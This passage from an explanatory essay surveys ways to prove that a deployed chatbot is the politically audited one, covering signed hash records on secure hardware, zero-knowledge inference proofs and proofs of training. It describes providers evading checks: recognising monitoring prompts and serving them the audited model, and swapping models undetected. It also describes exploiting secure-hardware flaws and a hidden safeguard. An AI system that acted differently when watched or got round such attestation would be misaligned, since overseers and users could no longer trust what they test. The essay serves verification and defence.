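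A tester who finds a difference can't tell what caused it, for the reasons Camargo's proof gives. Finding no difference is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. It warns against treating a pass as proof that the models match, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A company could also recognise the monitoring prompts and use the old model to answer them.

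*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also alter their output, for example with default system prompts, so the method has to tolerate these changes to avoid false alarms. That tolerance is a drawback for a political auditor, who may be looking for a changed system prompt.

### Signing the system's fingerprints

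A company can offer stronger evidence than its answers, starting with a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the company to the file without revealing it.

A published hash doesn't show that the company is using the file. Secure hardware can fill this gap. It runs code in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to alter, calculates the hashes of what it loads, and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Camargo proposes a signed record for AI systems, which in slightly simplified form is:

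R = Sign(H(weights), H(system prompt), H(steering policy), H(serving code), time)

H stands for the hash of each file. A fuller record would also cover search rules, filters and the settings for choosing words.

Here is how it could work for an invented chatbot. An auditor examines the system on Monday, and on Tuesday the company adds one sentence to the system prompt. The fingerprints are cut to four characters:

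| File | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| System prompt | 77e0 | b52d |
| Steering policy (empty) | e3b0 | e3b0 |
| Serving code | 5d08 | 5d08 |

1. The auditor reads the files, tests the system and signs a report that lists the four Monday fingerprints.
2. The company enters them in a public log. It can add entries later but can't remove or alter old ones without detection.
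3. When a server starts, its secure hardware fingerprints the files it loads.
4. A user opens the app, and the user's phone sends the server a random number. The hardware returns a signed record containing that number, so the company can't reuse an old record.
5. The phone checks the signature, looks up the fingerprints in the log and compares them with the auditor's report.
6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the user's question so that only that server can read it.

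Without the last step, the company could show the phone an honest server and let a different one answer.

On Tuesday the hardware reports b52d for the prompt. If the company hasn't logged the new prompt, the phone doesn't send the question. If the company has logged it, the phone can send the question and warn the user that the audit doesn't cover the current prompt. The company can still correct mistakes, but it can't make a change in secret. A government buyer that relies on a vendor's promise to give notice of changes could use the same check.

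Someone who has never seen the steering policy file can tell from its hash whether it is empty, because all empty files have the same hash. The auditor still has to read the serving code to check that it takes steering instructions only from that file.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside secure hardware, which then signs a statement linking the model's hash to the test and the score. When a user later sends a prompt, the hardware can sign a second statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer. If someone ran Anthropic's paired political prompts this way, users could get evidence with each answer that it came from the model that earned a particular score. The hashed files would also have to include the system prompt and any steering.

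The extra computing is modest. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware fingerprints the weights once, at startup, and one signature can cover a whole batch of requests. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide for companies that run models on its chips, describes a setup in which any change to the serving software or policy-relevant settings changes the signed measurements.

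A company without such hardware could begin by signing the list itself and attaching it to every answer. Users would have to trust the company, but a false list would be a specific written claim that a whistleblower or a court could later check against the real files.

### Apple's precedent and the attacks on it

Apple already uses most of the technology needed for such proof, though to protect privacy rather than to verify neutrality. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple keeps a public log of measurements of all the code these servers run, and a user's device sends data only to a server that attests to running software in the log. Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it so researchers can inspect it.

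The log would preserve evidence of even a short-lived change. But with a publication delay of up to 90 days, an election could be over before outsiders read the software that ran during the campaign. A log used to check neutrality would need faster publication, at least for prompts.

Apple's design also removes identifying details from each request and hides the user's internet address, so that an attacker who controls a few servers can't steer particular people's requests to them. This would make it harder for a company to send conservatives and liberals to different versions of a model. But a chatbot that remembers its users' past conversations would still have plenty of clues to their politics.

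Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware, usually by measuring side effects such as timing or by attaching equipment to the machine. Someone who extracts a signing key can produce valid signatures for a system that isn't running. This matters more when the company under suspicion owns the data centre, because it has unlimited physical access to the hardware.

To guard against such attacks, Apple photographs the components of its servers in high resolution before sealing them, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would extend to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. There, Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the hardware. For the most sensitive components, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to fake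 it. Apple does not rely on secure hardware alone to stop side-channel attacks, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. A chatbot company could use the same approach on servers rented in another company's data centre.

Users who trust the signatures are also relying on people, because they are trusting Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers those controls from May 2025 to April 2026.

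Software has caused the more recent failures. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes incidents at two small providers that sell private AI services on secure hardware. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker ran malicious code through a security hole in the software inside it. Volunteer reviewers had noticed only part of the problem in August, three months before the attack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that such providers use.

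Those attacks threatened users' privacy, but similar flaws could undermine a neutrality claim. If the hardware fingerprints the weights only at startup, and reviewers overlook a way to update them afterwards, the company could replace the model without changing the signed record. Someone has to read the logged code carefully to catch such flaws, and so far mostly volunteers have done this.

### Proving an answer with mathematics

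A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip. The company commits to its weights, answers a question, and produces a proof that those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

The checker doesn't have to repeat the model's work. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a method from the 1970s shows how to check such a multiplication cheaply. Suppose the company claims that A × B = C, where each is a table with n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether:

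A × (B × r) = C × r

The test takes roughly n² steps, while multiplying the tables the ordinary way takes n³. If C is wrong, one test misses the error at most half the time, so 20 tests all miss it less than once in a million. Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of the same idea, along with cryptography that hides the numbers.

The checking is fast, but producing the proof is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one well-known system, zkLLM, on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

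| | zkLLM | The paper's lighter method |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the company | 388.3 seconds | A few milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time for the checker | 2.36 seconds | 0.012 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Not entirely |

With the lighter method, the company commits to every intermediate result and then reveals a small part for inspection. Each proof therefore exposes some of the model's weights, and a company that published many proofs could gradually reveal its model.

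Without special hardware, proofs are slow even for very old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove a 16-token input to the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version. Even Llama 2 7B, which is larger than any GPT-2, is tiny compared with today's leading chatbots. *NanoZK* (2026) shortens the wait by proving all of a model's layers at the same time on different machines, though this doesn't reduce the total work.

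Proving that every answer came from the examined model is unrealistic, but a company could prove it for a random selection. The company would sign each answer when it sends it, and outsiders would later choose which ones it has to prove. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this kind of spot check to both fine-tuning and answering. If a company uses a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it. At zkLLM's speed for the 7-billion-weight model, one machine could produce those proofs in about 32 hours. For an intervention as rare as the original safeguard on Claude Fable 5, which affected 0.03% of traffic, the same chance of detection would require proving about 10,000 answers, which would take one machine 45 days.

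Such a proof could rule out the bonus Camargo describes, because an answer that depended on the bonus would not follow from the committed weights alone. But the proof must also cover the random choice of words. Otherwise the company could generate ten genuine answers and send the one that favours its side. The company could avoid this suspicion by committing to its random numbers before it sees the question.

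### Proving how a company trained the model

All the methods so far start from finished weights. To support a claim such as "we did not train for a slant", the company would have to prove how it produced the weights.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed a way for a company to prove how it trained a model. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used between copies. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that each result matches the next saved copy. The verifier has to accept small mismatches because different chips round numbers differently.

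*SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers found ways to construct false records that pass the check and cost less than honest training. A company could therefore fake a respectable training history for a model it had trained on other data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check a company's claims about the data used to train a model. In one, the company commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, which leaves it less freedom to invent a training history afterwards. In another, a verifier tests a saved copy of the model for signs of the data the company says it used, since a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen. The checks caught all the attacks on *Proof-of-Learning* known at the time.

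Some newer work makes spot checks less demanding or more informative. *OVIG* (2026), for example, compares the direction in which each piece of data pushes the weights, and allows for ordinary rounding differences. *Training Witnesses* (2026) instead provides evidence that a company did not use particular data, whereas most earlier methods could show only that it did. A company accused of training on one party's campaign material could use such a method to answer the charge.

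The other direction replaces spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove the calculations on 512 tokens, for models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. Companies commonly train on more than 10 trillion tokens. At the largest model's speed, one machine would need about 81,000 years to prove a run on 10 trillion tokens, so proofs of complete training runs are a long way off.

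Fine-tuning is a more realistic target than full training because it uses far less data, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) designs proofs for that stage. Fine-tuning also matters politically, since Phan and colleagues changed a small model's political balance with about a thousand prompts. A spot check of a long run could easily miss a few hundred slanted training steps. If 300 of a million steps are false, a verifier who repeats 1,000 random steps has only a 26% chance of finding at least one. Repeating every step of a short fine-tuning stage would avoid that risk.

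*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes ZkAudit, perhaps the most useful idea for a political audit. The company commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed material, and the company proves that its answer is correct without revealing the data, including any copyrighted or private text. For example, an auditor could ask how many articles came from each news outlet, which would give a rough measure of political balance. For now, the cost of the first step limits ZkAudit to small models.

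Simpler products are not ready either. Mithril Security has been developing AICert, a tool that uses secure hardware to tie a model's weights to its training code and data. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned in August 2025 that companies should not yet use AICert for real systems.

### A proof about the wrong thing

Camargo points out that attestation can show that a policy ran, but not that the policy is politically neutral. An instruction to favour higher taxes has as valid a fingerprint as an instruction to be balanced. The same limit applies to zero-knowledge proofs and proofs of training. Someone still has to read the committed prompt, examine the data and judge the answers, and people disagree about what counts as neutral.

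Even an auditor who reads all of a model's training data may miss a trait the model learned from it. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless, and a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on that text.

When a model searches the live web, the company can commit in advance to its search rules but not to what the web will contain. The best it can do is sign a record of the pages it retrieved for each answer, so that an auditor can later check whether one side's articles were missing.

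### Can a secret safeguard be committed to?

Some safeguards work only if their details stay secret. For these, the company can publish a hash of the safeguard file as a commitment and show the file itself only to auditors, who can confirm that it is the one in use. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* handles a private system prompt this way.

A short prompt needs one extra precaution. If outsiders suspect that it contains a particular sentence, they can calculate that sentence's hash and compare. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditors:

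commitment = H(prompt + random string)

Anthropic could have published a cryptographic commitment to the classifier and steering vectors behind Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and let an auditor confirm that they applied to AI development and not to politics. The public would then have known that the safeguard existed and when it changed, but not how to get around it. Users still would not have been able to report its mistakes.

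An auditor might not need to open the file. Once the company has committed to the classifier, outsiders could choose fresh political questions, and the company could prove that none of them triggers it. Classifiers are often much smaller than the chatbots they guard, so this proof would take less computation than one for a full answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes using secure hardware to show that a declared safeguard ran, which takes even less computation.

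### What the major chatbots offer today

As of early December 2026, no major chatbot gives its users proof that the system answering them is the one tested for political bias. Several companies are building technology similar to what such proof would need, but their aim is to convince customers that nobody can read their data.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The service processes prompts in attested hardware that OpenAI is not supposed to be able to see into. Users of the ordinary ChatGPT app don't get this protection, and its announced purpose is unrelated to political balance.

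Google has a comparable system for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google has left further attestation for later. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that the system is hard to verify because outsiders have no copy of the software to inspect. It also finds that Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* presents only a high-level design, with nothing to deploy. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* covers both attestation and a public record of software releases, again to protect privacy.

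A Microsoft service for businesses comes closest to the invented example. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt, and anyone can check it. A company that can attest to its prompt version for privacy reasons could also do so to support claims of political neutrality.

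Neither Anthropic nor xAI gives users a signed link between its published system prompts and the running system. In July 2025, an instruction was missing from xAI's record, and such a link would have exposed it as soon as the first user connected.
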